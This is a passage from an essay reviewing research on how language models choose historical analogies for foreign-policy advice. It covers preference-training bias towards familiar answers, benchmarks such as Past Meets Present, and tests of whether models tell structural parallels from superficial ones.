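A model could also learn the comparison itself. When a strong state demands territory from a weak one, columnists mention Munich, as opponents of Trump's Ukraine proposal did in 2025. A model that has learned this pattern is likely to produce "Munich" when given a description of such a demand. This effect is separate from how often an event appears in the training text overall. The Normandy landings are also extremely famous, but hardly anyone mentions them in response to a territorial demand.

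If this is the cause, a model should offer Munich for the same kinds of crisis as commentators do. The number of times the training text pairs Munich with those kinds of crisis should also predict the model's choices better than the total number of times it mentions Munich. If a model offered Munich just as often for coups and trade disputes, that would be evidence against this explanation.

This would be the most direct way a model could repeat human errors, since it would reproduce a finished analogy along with whatever the columnists overlooked. *In War and Society, Large Language Models Are What We Make of* (Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds, 2024) makes a related claim about nuclear escalation, that a question on the subject will get an answer "primed for brinkmanship" because of both the character of Cold War discussions and the question itself, but it offers no counts. It is possible to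 trace a model's habit to its source, though. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Nobody appears to have done the same for Munich.

### Preference training and the taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers favour text that feels familiar, which they call typicality bias. They used a public dataset in which raters had scored answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness, and picked out 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness scores. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a model without preference training considered it more probable. (Some of this may reflect clear writing, which is both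 more helpful and easier to predict.)

They describe the reward that an answer receives as its true quality plus α × log *p*, where *p* is the answer's probability before preference training and α is the strength of the bias. Zero would mean no bias. They estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities. Preference training raises the reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its earlier self. The best solution multiplies each old probability by exp(reward/β). The familiarity part of the reward contributes a factor of *p* to the power α/β, which gives:

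new probability ∝ *p*^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β)

When several answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Their relative probabilities then depend only on their old probabilities raised to a power greater than one, so likely answers become likelier.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose that before preference training a model answers a crisis question with Munich 30% of the time, Vietnam 20%, Cuba 10%, and each of forty lesser-known cases 1%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 for the three famous cases and 0.0001 for each of the others. Dividing each square by their total, 0.144, gives the new probabilities.

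| Case | Before | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 30% | 50% | 62% |
| Vietnam | 20% | 27% | 28% |
| Cuba | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Forty others together | 40% | 12% | 3% |

The combined probability of the three famous cases rises from 60% to about 97%. An obscure case that was thirty times less likely than Munich is now nine hundred times less likely. Raters could prevent this by rewarding a better-fitting case, because the quality factor would no longer cancel. But that factor would have to multiply the obscure case's weight by 900 to make it as likely as Munich, and raters who have never heard of Abadan are unlikely to reward it that much.

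The example treats each case as a single answer, but the formula applies to whole texts, and a model can cite Munich in thousands of wordings. If Munich's 30% were spread over thirty times as many equally likely wordings as an obscure case's 1%, squaring the probability of each wording would leave the ratio between the two cases unchanged. The real effect on analogies could therefore be much smaller than the table suggests.

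Models show this kind of concentration on simple questions. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the answers were concentrated on a few, such as California and Texas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and scored the answers for similarity, with 1 meaning a perfect match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most chose a river. If models choose historical analogies the same way, an official who hears "Munich" from three chatbots has learned little more than if only one had suggested it.

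*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Answers to the same question score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, so 0.8 is not much above that baseline. The paper's own test of 15 models did confirm the concentration, with rivers in 80.5% of 750 answers. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team had a usable set of human answers to compare with the models' answers. A study of analogies would face the same problem. If a model cites Munich in 60% of its answers, it is more prone to famous cases than historians or officials are only if they cite Munich less often.

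It is also unclear how much of the narrowing comes from preference training. Before preference training, developers usually train a model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the diversity of meaning in answers after each stage for two versions of the Olmo 3 model, averaged over 15 tasks. The version built to reason at length lost 62% of its original diversity in supervised fine-tuning and only 4% in preference training. The version built to answer directly lost 38% and then 23%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, on poems, the larger drop also came in the earlier stage, with diversity scores falling from 45.4% to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and then to 10.8% after preference training.

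Karouzos and colleagues link the reasoning version's steep early loss of diversity to its example answers, which came from only two other models. A model could likewise pick up a habit of citing Munich from the models that wrote its training examples. They also found that some of the loss is welcome. On one programming test, only 38% of it came from reduced variety among correct answers, and the rest came from eliminating wrong ones. A model that stopped offering bad parallels would also look less diverse.

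Other factors may also contribute. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that the fixed markers chat systems place around messages are enough on their own to make answers less varied. Automated raters may also favour predictable text, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that the later stages of training barely strengthen this bias, even though they make the model's own writing more predictable.

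Researchers could test this fairly with open models, whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. They could give every copy the same crises in the same format and count the cases it cites. If typicality bias is the cause, the share of famous cases should rise during preference training, most of all where several cases fit about equally well. If the share rises only before preference training, or not at all, something other than typicality bias is responsible.

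### Incidental wording in the prompt

Details such as boxcars and a Winston Churchill Hall, which swayed Gilovich's students, could also steer a model towards the Second World War.

*Same question, different history* (2026) provides some support from outside security. It found that, for inventions claimed by several countries, a model was significantly more likely to name a country's claimant when asked in that country's language. A question about a canal might likewise produce different precedents in Arabic and in English. Closer to the subject, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models were less inclined to gamble when choices were framed in the vocabulary of diplomacy and border disputes than in civilian versions of similar choices. That is weaker evidence for a surface effect, because a border dispute really differs from a business decision and may call for more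 caution.

Researchers could run Gilovich's experiment on models, varying the surface details of a scenario and comparing the cases the models cite. If the mix of cases stays the same, surface cues don't explain the models' choices. But such cues need not favour the most famous case. For example, mentioning a canal in the prompt might lead a model to cite Suez first instead of Munich.

### Reasons to expect the opposite

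A model's training text covers far more crises than any official has read about. It probably includes Abadan, which Eden's ministers seem to have ignored, because Abadan is in the history books. Models also have no formative years of the kind Jervis described. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, answers can be too varied rather than too uniform.

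People with generational memories wrote the training text, which weakens the argument from generational memory. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, gives the example of a Chinese commander who is cautious in mountains because of the 1979 war with Vietnam. It suggests that a language model trained on Chinese military memoirs could pick up this detail. A model may have absorbed the memories of many generations, weighted by how much each generation wrote.

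Models can also easily produce many candidates. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), one answer could cover only about 6% of the valid answers to a set of simple questions. When the researchers asked for up to 100 answers, two models covered more than 92%. Those questions only required lists, so the result doesn't show whether a long list of precedents would contain good ones. Someone also has to ask for the list. If broad knowledge keeps models from favouring famous cases, lesser-known cases should appear in their advice without being requested, about as often as they do in advice from historians.

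### What the training text may lack

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, explaining why models escalated in her team's wargames, told Politico that "the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, her team suspects that the cause is the training text, because the literature dwells on conflict and rarely covers peaceful outcomes, such as the end of the Cuban missile crisis, in detail. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which Schneider co-wrote, more cautiously suggests that scholars of international relations have studied escalation between nations more than de-escalation, and adds that the hypothesis still needs testing.

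Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at the US Marine Corps University, is more worried about how little serious military writing models are trained on. In *Building a New Brain*, Jensen (2025) warns that unless someone organises history and doctrine for them, models will still contain more information about celebrities than about Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, or William Slim, a British general of the Second World War.

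Both could be right. The Cuban missile crisis is a poor example for Schneider's argument, since historians have written about it for six decades. Her argument works better for crises that ended so quietly that few people wrote about them. Jensen's comparison with celebrities is also incomplete, because analogies depend on how the historical cases compare with one another, and a model could contain a lot of gossip and still contain plenty of military history.

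Explanations of this kind are also easy to produce after the fact. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, which Jensen co-wrote at CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that models leaned towards cooperation and attributed this to how often training text discusses Western-led institutions. Training text has therefore been used to explain both too much escalation and too much cooperation. A further CSIS summary of that research, *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, reported that two sizes of Meta's Llama model leaned in opposite directions, which is hard to explain by training text alone.

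Researchers could start by comparing how much text in an open training corpus describes crises that ended in war with how much describes crises that ended in a settlement. They could then further train three copies of one model, one on detailed accounts of settled crises, one on the same amount of general military history, and one on unrelated text. If Schneider is right, only the accounts of settlements should make the model cite peaceful precedents more often. If the problem is the general shortage that Jensen describes, the military history should also broaden the range of cases the model cites and reduce its factual errors about them. If neither of the first two copies differs from the third, the cause is probably preference training or the prompt.

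## Tests that ask models to name a historical parallel

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked models for historical parallels in *Past Meets Present*, which they believe is the first AI study of historical analogy. They gave a model the name and description of an event and asked for the past event that made the best analogy. The study therefore provides direct evidence only about analogies that models are prompted to make. The models were not advising anyone, and the events included pandemics and cultural movements as well as wars.

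### Events with and without an accepted parallel

Li and colleagues first collected 20 comparisons that newspapers, historians and politicians commonly make, such as Covid-19 with the influenza pandemic of 1918. They left out controversial comparisons and ones they considered misuses, so each of the 20 had an accepted answer. This makes answers easy to mark, but it limits what researchers can learn from the set about security advice, where the most common analogies, especially Munich, are usually controversial.

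A model could also name a generally accepted parallel just by repeating its training text, so the researchers added 160 events that have none, taken from a Google Arts and Culture collection of 658. Of the 160, 50 concerned war, 50 politics, 50 culture and society, and 10 the economy.

They compared two main ways of finding a match. One retrieved it from a fixed pool, the Google collection. A program converted each event's description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picked the event in the collection whose numbers were closest to those of the event being matched. In a variant, the program picked the ten closest events and a language model chose among them.

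In the other method, free generation, the model named a past event from what it had learned in training. It either answered straight away or proposed ten candidates and chose one after a check against Wikipedia had removed any invented events. Another version had the model compare short summaries of the events instead of long descriptions. The researchers also had models criticise their own candidates, which improved the results somewhat. The main models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, both long superseded, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems.

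### A score with a penalty for shared words

The 160 general events had no answer key, so Li and colleagues needed another way to grade the analogies. They had GPT-4 summarise each event in four sentences, covering its topic, background, process and result. GPT-4 then compared the two events on each of the four and rated their abstract similarity from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (nearly the same situation). The researchers also calculated literal similarity, which is the number of different words that two summaries share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring common words such as "the". The score combines them:

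score = sum over the four parts of weight × abstract similarity × max(0.35 − literal similarity, 0)

Suppose a proposed parallel gets abstract ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 3, with the literal similarities shown below.

| Part | Weight | Abstract | Literal | 0.35 − literal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.5 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Background | 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Process | 2 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
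| Result | 2 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Total | | | | | 4.15 |

An analogy with top ratings and no shared words gets the maximum score of 7.7. Process and result count four times as much as topic, which suits analogies meant to predict outcomes.

The penalty for shared words is harder to defend. It is meant to favour parallels that share ideas over ones that merely share names, and to stop an event from scoring well as a match for itself. But it can also rank a weaker match above a stronger one. A process rating of 4 with a literal similarity of 0.15 contributes 1.6 points, while a rating of 3 with a literal similarity of 0.05 contributes 1.8. The penalty would probably lower Abadan's score as a parallel for Suez. Summaries of both crises would mention Britain, nationalisation and a company, and each shared word would reduce the score, even though these words describe much of what made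 Abadan worth remembering in 1956.

This affected the results. For the general events, the closest event in the pool had higher average abstract ratings on all four parts than the event GPT-3.5 named straight away (2.97 against 2.63 for process, for example). But GPT-3.5's answers scored slightly higher overall (3.69 against 3.64) because they shared fewer words with the original event.

To check the score, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 produce four analogies for each of the 20 popular events and asked three history undergraduates to rank them. The students agreed with each other almost perfectly, and the score's rankings correlated with theirs at about 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, the researchers had chosen the weights and the 0.35 threshold to get the best agreement on those same 20 events, so agreement on new events could well be lower.

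### Better answers where the parallel is already well known

| Method | GPT-3.5, popular | GPT-3.5, general | Llama, popular | Llama, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest event in the pool | 3.67 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 3.64 |
| Model chooses from the ten closest | 3.41 | 3.21 | 3.38 | 3.60 |
| Model names one event directly | 3.97 | 3.69 | 3.90 | 3.73 |
| Model proposes ten, then chooses | 3.74 | 3.65 | 3.81 | 3.77 |
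| The same, with summaries | 4.14 | 3.83 | 3.92 | 3.90 |

(The first row is identical for both models because no language model takes part in the choice.)

Parallels that models generated freely scored an average of 0.25 points higher than those retrieved from a fixed pool. Li and colleagues think this is because no fixed collection can cover all of history. But many of the differences are small. On the general events, for example, the 95% confidence interval is 3.54 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5's direct answers and 3.50 to 3.78 for the closest event in the pool. Letting a model choose from the ten closest events gave worse results than taking the closest one, so these models did not always pick a good case when it was on the list.

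When models answered directly, they scored lower on general events than on popular ones, falling from 3.97 to 3.69 for GPT-3.5 and from 3.90 to 3.73 for Llama. Li and colleagues suggest that the accepted comparisons had leaked into the training data, so the models were partly remembering the answers. The history students' rankings support this for GPT-3.5. Compared with its answers by other methods, its direct answers ranked well on the popular events and poorly on the general ones. This is the closest thing to evidence that models learn ready-made comparisons from commentary, as they might from columnists who habitually mention Munich.

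Llama's scores support the leakage explanation less well. Its answers to the general events got higher abstract ratings than its answers to the popular ones on topic, background and process, and lower ratings only on result. Its overall score fell mainly because the answers shared more words with the events. GPT-3.5's abstract ratings fell on every part except background, but something other than leakage could explain that. Commentators may have settled on parallels for the popular events because good ones exist, while some of the general events may have no close match in history.

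### Repeating a country is not the same as choosing a famous case

Li and colleagues say that models fall into "stereotypes", by which they mean offering a past event that involves the same countries or people as the present one but not the same core idea. The term does not refer to the habit of citing Munich for everything. They measure stereotyping by literal similarity.

A model can avoid repeating the countries named in a question and still favour famous cases. If someone asks for a parallel to a new border clash between China and India, the score treats the two countries' war of 1962 as stereotyped because it repeats both names, and Munich as more original because it repeats neither. An adviser who cited Munich for every crisis outside Europe would therefore score very well for avoiding stereotypes. The study doesn't show whether models favour famous cases, because it doesn't compare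 how often each event came up with how well known the event is.

Newer models tend to reuse a few sources when they make everyday analogies. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.5, sentences and short stories from collections of analogies and metaphors. They asked for ten distinct and diverse analogies for each. On average, the ten answers fell into only about two groups by subject. Grok 4.5 had the most variety, averaging 3.5 groups, while the small model Qwen3-8B averaged fewer than two. Given a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", models kept returning to books and quiet rivers.

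Another model, GPT-4o-mini, did the grouping, but people who checked a tenth of the data agreed with it 95% of the time. If the same is true of historical analogies, an official who asks for ten precedents may get several variations on two or three. But it isn't clear that the result carries over, because a metaphor about character can draw on anything, while a request for precedents limits the answers to past events.

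### Recognising an event with the names removed

People often fail to recall a past case that shares only its causal structure with the present one. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) studies hidden meanings in fiction, but its test also bears on whether models have the same difficulty. The researchers used a model to write 270 fantasy and science fiction stories, each based on one of 27 real events, without naming the people or places involved. In one story, a council of scribes declares a matriarch's rule illegitimate. In response, she places the realm under a magical veil and locks up her critics, and her son then forces people through "Soul-Binding" rituals. The story represents the Emergency of 1975–77 in India, when Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties and her son Sanjay promoted a campaign of forced sterilisation.

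The researchers then varied how they asked models about the stories. GPT-5 named the right event 93% of the time when the prompt told it to act as a historian and look for an allusion to a real event, but 45% of the time when the prompt only asked for an in-depth analysis of the story. The rate fell from 63% to 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This resembles the gap between prompted and spontaneous analogies in people. A model that says nothing about history may still have a relevant case available. (It may also have noticed the allusion and simply not mentioned it, since nobody had asked.)

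The test differs greatly from giving security advice. The paper describes its stories as not subtle, and the model that wrote them was instructed to include hidden clues. A real crisis is also not a retelling of one past event, so there is often no single right answer. The 27 events include famous cases, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and obscure ones, such as the 1974 bombing of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Tokyo, but the two kinds cannot be compared because the paper gives no results for individual events.

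Ahuja and colleagues also tested a surface cue by adding to some prompts an author's name typical of the country where the event took place, such as an Indian name for an Indian event. With the name added, GPT-5's success rate in the general analysis rose from 45% to 57%. The name gave no information about the plot, but it narrowed down the country and always suggested the right one. The researchers did not test misleading names, which would be closer to mentioning a Winston Churchill Hall in a crisis unrelated to the 1930s.

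### One event, two descriptions

How someone describes an event can also change the parallel a model names. Li and colleagues described several controversial events from opposing points of view and had GPT-3.5 find an analogy for each description. One description of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 portrayed the crowd as citizens protesting election fraud and defending democracy. The model compared this to the storming of the Bastille, the Paris fortress whose capture in 1789 came to symbolise the French Revolution. When the description instead portrayed an attempt to overturn a legitimate election by force, the model named the Reichstag fire of 1933, which the Nazis used as a pretext for suspending civil liberties in Germany.

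Models compared the removal of statues during the American protests of 2020 to the civil rights movement when the description stressed racial justice, and to China's Cultural Revolution when it stressed the destruction of heritage. But they compared Edward Snowden's leak of American surveillance secrets to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War leaked in 1971, whether the description made Snowden a defender of privacy or a traitor. The paper presents these as typical cases and doesn't report how often a new description changed the analogy.

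The result shows that the model's analogy depends on the account it receives, which is partly what one would want. It does not show that irrelevant details mislead the model. The details Gilovich planted in his experiment had no bearing on the strategic problem, whereas Li and colleagues' descriptions disagree about what the crowd wanted and whether the election was legitimate. Someone who believed the first description would have good reason to think of the Bastille.

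The danger for an official is that the analogy repeats the official's own view of the crisis and makes it seem supported by history. A model may well offer Munich if a briefing calls Gagrach's missile fire unprovoked aggression, but it may offer a case that ended in a bargain if the briefing calls the same attack a desperate attempt to obtain computers. In the Capitol example, the prompt named the event, so a model that had learned about it could have questioned the claim of election fraud. But the task called only for a parallel, which left no natural place to object.

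The Reichstag fire is also an odd choice. It mattered because a government already in power exploited it, whereas the description was of a crowd trying to stop a transfer of power. Armed Civil Guards seized the Spanish parliament in February 1981 during a vote on a new prime minister, which is arguably a closer match but much less famous outside Spain. All the answers in these published examples are well-known events, as one would expect if models favour famous events, but there are only a handful of examples, and they were chosen to illustrate a different point.

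Models can also give a distorted account of a past event if a user asks for one. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) paired a mainstream account of each of 500 contested events with a revisionist one, such as an official denial of a massacre. They asked five mid-sized models for various kinds of text, including policy briefs, and had other models judge which account each text was closer to. With neutral prompts, 11% to 32% of responses, depending on the model, did not align with the mainstream account. When the prompt explicitly requested the revisionist version, the range was 81% to 97%.

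The study tested whether models comply with a direct request, which is a much stronger push than a slanted description, and it did not involve analogies. The result still matters because an analogy depends on an accurate account of the source case. If an official asks a model for a history of Munich that supports a particular policy, the model may write one.

### Which cases a model knows, and which it can recall

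A model can only name cases it has learned about. If models had learned much more about American and European history than about the history of other regions, that alone could lead them to name Western cases more often, even without a tendency to pick famous ones.

High scores on general tests don't show how well a model can name historical parallels. GPT-4 Turbo answered 95.8% of questions correctly on the high-school world history section of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. But *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) found that MMLU has no questions about the Cuban missile crisis or the Arab Spring.

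*Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, presents a much harder test. It uses a database of about 600 past societies to ask whether a given society had a particular feature, such as writing. Models had to answer present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent, so they needed to know how good the evidence was as well as what it suggested. The seven models tested in August 2024 scored from 33.6% to 46.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

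GPT-4 Turbo, the best of them overall, got these scores by region and period:

| Region or period | Score |
|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% |
| Europe | 44.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% |
| Oceania | 38.0% |
| 8000–6000 BCE | 55.3% |
| 1500–2000 CE | 38.7% |

These results only partly match the expectation that models know the West and the recent past best. Accuracy was lowest for Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa, but it was not highest for Europe, and it was higher for the remote past than for recent centuries. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the small amount known about early societies is easier to master than the complexities of later ones. Most of the data concerns the period before 1850. A model could know that a kingdom had courts and a professional army without knowing how any of its crises ended, which an adviser needs to know. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, part of a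 database of AI tests, lists results for only seven models, so it is hard to say how much current models have improved.

Other tests have also found gaps outside English-language history. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which introduces a test based on Polish school-leaving exams, cites a 2025 study by Chartier and colleagues in which models did worse on non-Anglophone history, including that of France. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), Gao, Wang and colleagues gave 18 models research questions about China's imperial examination system and reported that even the best struggled with the complex ones. Those questions required weighing evidence as well as knowing facts, so unfamiliar material was not the only difficulty.

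Fame also affects how well models recognise a subject. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between views of a subject's English Wikipedia page and how well models recognise it, in a sample of 78 subjects such as universities and bridges. The sample did not include crises. Fame helped models recognise a subject's name much more than it helped them give its founding date. Similarly, a model could readily name a famous crisis but still be unreliable on the details needed for a sound mapping.

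The best recent evidence suggests that leading models have stored most obscure facts but have trouble recalling them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to that fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing detail. To see whether the model could recall the fact, they asked ordinary questions without the passage.

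Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 85% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages but only 63% of those from the least viewed. Letting the model reason before answering reduced that gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

*LLMpedia* (2026) also suggests that models know more about obscure subjects than ordinary tests show. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles on subjects it chose, and 433 of a random sample of 1,000 subjects had no Wikipedia page. Where a web search found usable evidence, 58% of what the model had written about these 433 subjects was verifiably true and less than 1% was false. The rest could not be confirmed or refuted, so the true error rate may be higher.

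Neither study was about history in particular, but together they suggest that a current model has probably encountered Abadan in training, and that the more likely failure is not recalling it when an official describes a new crisis over a canal. Calderon and colleagues also found that most models were worse at answering questions that reversed the order of the original text, which may make this failure more likely. For instance, a model might correctly answer where Oasis played its first concert, but not which band played its first concert at that venue. A history book usually names a crisis and then describes it, whereas an adviser starts with a description and has to find the name. The reversed questions were no harder than the others in multiple-choice form, so a model might recognise Abadan as relevant on a list of possible precedents even if it would not recall it unaided.

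## Can models tell a sound parallel from a superficial one?

If an official describes a new dispute over a canal and a model suggests both Munich and Abadan as parallels, the better one helps only if someone picks it. Li and colleagues had models choose from a shortlist of past events and found that they did not always choose well. Other researchers have studied this choice in more detail, using short stories and business problems. None of their work involved security advice, but it examines how models choose between parallels, the step at which Johnson's advisers went wrong when they compared Vietnam with Korea.

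### Two stories and two problems

Much of this research grew out of the tumour problem described earlier, which the psychologists Gick and Holyoak used in a 1980 study. Few people solved it by thinking, without a prompt, of the story about a general whose soldiers converge on a fort. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) recounts that once the researchers told people to use the story, everyone solved the problem in the first experiment, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in the second.

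The basic version of the experiment supplies a single, correct story, but an adviser in a crisis has many cases to choose from, most of them wrong. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) added a choice by using two stories and two business problems.

In one story, a doctor destroys a tumour with several beams from different angles. This story fits the problem of a factory that needs more supplies than either the roads or the railway can carry, because the factory can split its deliveries between them. In the other story, shipwrecked sailors say that dolphins pushed them to safety. Dolphins push swimmers in all directions, but only the sailors who reached land could tell anyone. This story fits the problem of a company whose voluntary training scheme seemed to raise productivity by 23%, but whose productivity fell by 8% when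 it made the scheme compulsory. Employees had been free to quit the voluntary scheme, so the good results came only from those who stayed.

The researchers gave both stories and one of the problems to 199 business students, and to GPT-4 in 60 separate runs, and asked for as many solutions as possible. In the hint condition, they added that "one of the stories" could help. They recorded which stories each answer listed as used. Precision is the share of listed stories that fitted the problem. Recall is the share of fitting stories that the answers listed. The table shows the results with the hint, plus an imaginary adviser that lists both stories every time.

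| Adviser and story | Claimed it when it fitted | Claimed it when it did not | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, tumour | 12 of 46 | 6 of 46 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| People, dolphins | 18 of 46 | 6 of 46 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, tumour | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, dolphins | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Always claims both | every time | every time | 0.50 | 1.00 |

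Without the hint, GPT-4 never said it had used a story. People rarely did either. All 13 of their claims about the dolphins were right, but only three of their seven claims about the tumour were. (The paper's text calls their precision for the tumour story perfect, while its table gives 0.42.)

Puranam and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is better at finding analogies and people are better at judging them, and suggest that AI should propose analogies for people to choose from. The last row of the table weakens both halves of that conclusion. Exactly one of the two stories fits each problem, so an adviser could get GPT-4's scores without reading them by picking both every time. GPT-4 picked both in all but one of its 30 runs with the hint. Its perfect recall is also weak evidence that it is good at finding analogies, since it had already been given both stories.

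GPT-4 may have been doing what the hint seemed to call for, a possibility the researchers raise and call a "demand effect". The new instruction explains the jump from no claims to almost every possible claim more easily than a change in judgement does. Although the hint mentioned one story, an obedient model could still have listed an idea from each, because the task also called for as many solutions as possible.

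GPT-4 looks better judged by its solutions than by its claims. It solved the factory problem in one run out of 15 without the hint and in all 15 with it, so it could apply the tumour story correctly even while adding useless ideas from the dolphin story. It solved the training problem in 14 runs out of 15 without the hint, presumably because the bias involved is well known and can be spotted without the dolphin story. Among the 46 people who had the hint, 12 claimed the right story for the factory problem but only four solved it, so naming the right source case is evidently easier than using it. The human precision figures rest on few claims, and 12 right out of 18 could be luck.

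The researchers coded most of GPT-4's false analogies as surface matches, such as an answer that used the dolphins to propose moving goods with underwater drones. They found that people more often matched the wrong causal pattern. The distinction between these errors is hard to apply. When GPT-4 compared compulsory training to radiation that harms healthy tissue, the researchers coded the error as surface, but they coded a student's nearly identical comparison as structural.

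The experiment tested one model, as it stood in September 2024, on business problems with known answers. The precision figure in particular does not transfer to security advice. An adviser that endorsed all ten of an official's possible precedents would have a precision of 0.10 if only one fitted.

### Choosing between a lookalike and a match

A forced choice avoids this problem because a model can't endorse every story. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 forced choices between stories from Gentner and colleagues' collection, along with several other kinds of test. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning one nobody had directly trained it to have. On most puzzles made of digits, letters and single words, it matched or beat the average person tested.

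Stories were the exception, and university students clearly did better on them than GPT-3. Each question gave a source story and two candidates that described similar events, but only one candidate had the same causes as the source. When the candidates had different characters from the source story, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than guessing. GPT-4 did better in an initial test.

Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the tumour problem. It found the converging-rays solution after reading the story about the general, but missed it when the prompt also included two irrelevant stories. It found the solution again when told to consider the earlier stories. People in the original experiments did the same. The trial was informal, but it suggests that irrelevant material can stop a model from using a sound parallel in its prompt.

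Lewis and Mitchell (2024) suspected that the models were relying on resemblance to their training text, so in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* they changed the puzzles in ways that should not matter to anyone reasoning abstractly. In the digit puzzles, moving the blank from its usual corner cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%. On the simplest letter puzzles, many of which used reordered or invented alphabets, people scored 75% and GPT-4 45%. Webb and colleagues replied that unfamiliar alphabets test counting, and that a version of GPT-4 able to run code could solve many of the puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell answered that working out which letter comes next requires no counting.

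Their tests with stories are closer to the problem of choosing a precedent. In one source story, a mule thinks some pears look rotten and wants to get a few to check, but can't reach them. In the matching story, Cindy thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the non-matching story, Cindy wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. The facts in the two Cindy stories are almost the same, but in the non-matching one she doubts the records because she can't have them.

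GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first and for 13 of the 18 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. If this order effect in GPT-4 carried over to security advice, the order in which an official listed possible precedents could change which one the model chose. Lewis and Mitchell then rewrote the right answers so that their sentences no longer paralleled those of the source story. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's from 78% to 70%. People evidently used this superficial cue too, and with only 18 stories, GPT-4's larger drop may be due to chance.

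*Zero-shot Comparison of Large Language Models (LLMs) Reasoning Abilities on Long-text Analogies*, by Combs, Bihl and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested surface similarity more directly. Thirteen models ranked five stories by how analogous they were to a source story. One had the same characters and events as the source but different causal relations, and another had different characters but the same causal relations. GPT-4 ranked the story with the same characters above the one with the same causal relations in 12 of 16 sets, Claude 3 Sonnet in 14, and the newer GPT-4o in eight.

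The students in Gentner and colleagues' experiment strongly preferred structural matches of this kind, but the researchers had asked them how well one story supported conclusions about the other. The models only had to say which story was "most analogous", which is a vaguer question. The structural match always appeared before the lookalike, so a bias towards earlier answers, like GPT-4's, should have favoured the structural match. On a second set of stories, the best score Combs and colleagues recorded was 46%, compared with 33% for guessing.

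### What happens inside a model when it picks the lookalike

A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and recalculates it in a series of layers. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, examined these numbers in open models of modest size. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish pairs of analogous stories from pairs that merely used similar nouns. In the middle layers of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, the probe was right 82.9% of the time on average. The numbers therefore contained some information about whether a parallel was sound or superficial, even though the model sometimes chose wrongly.

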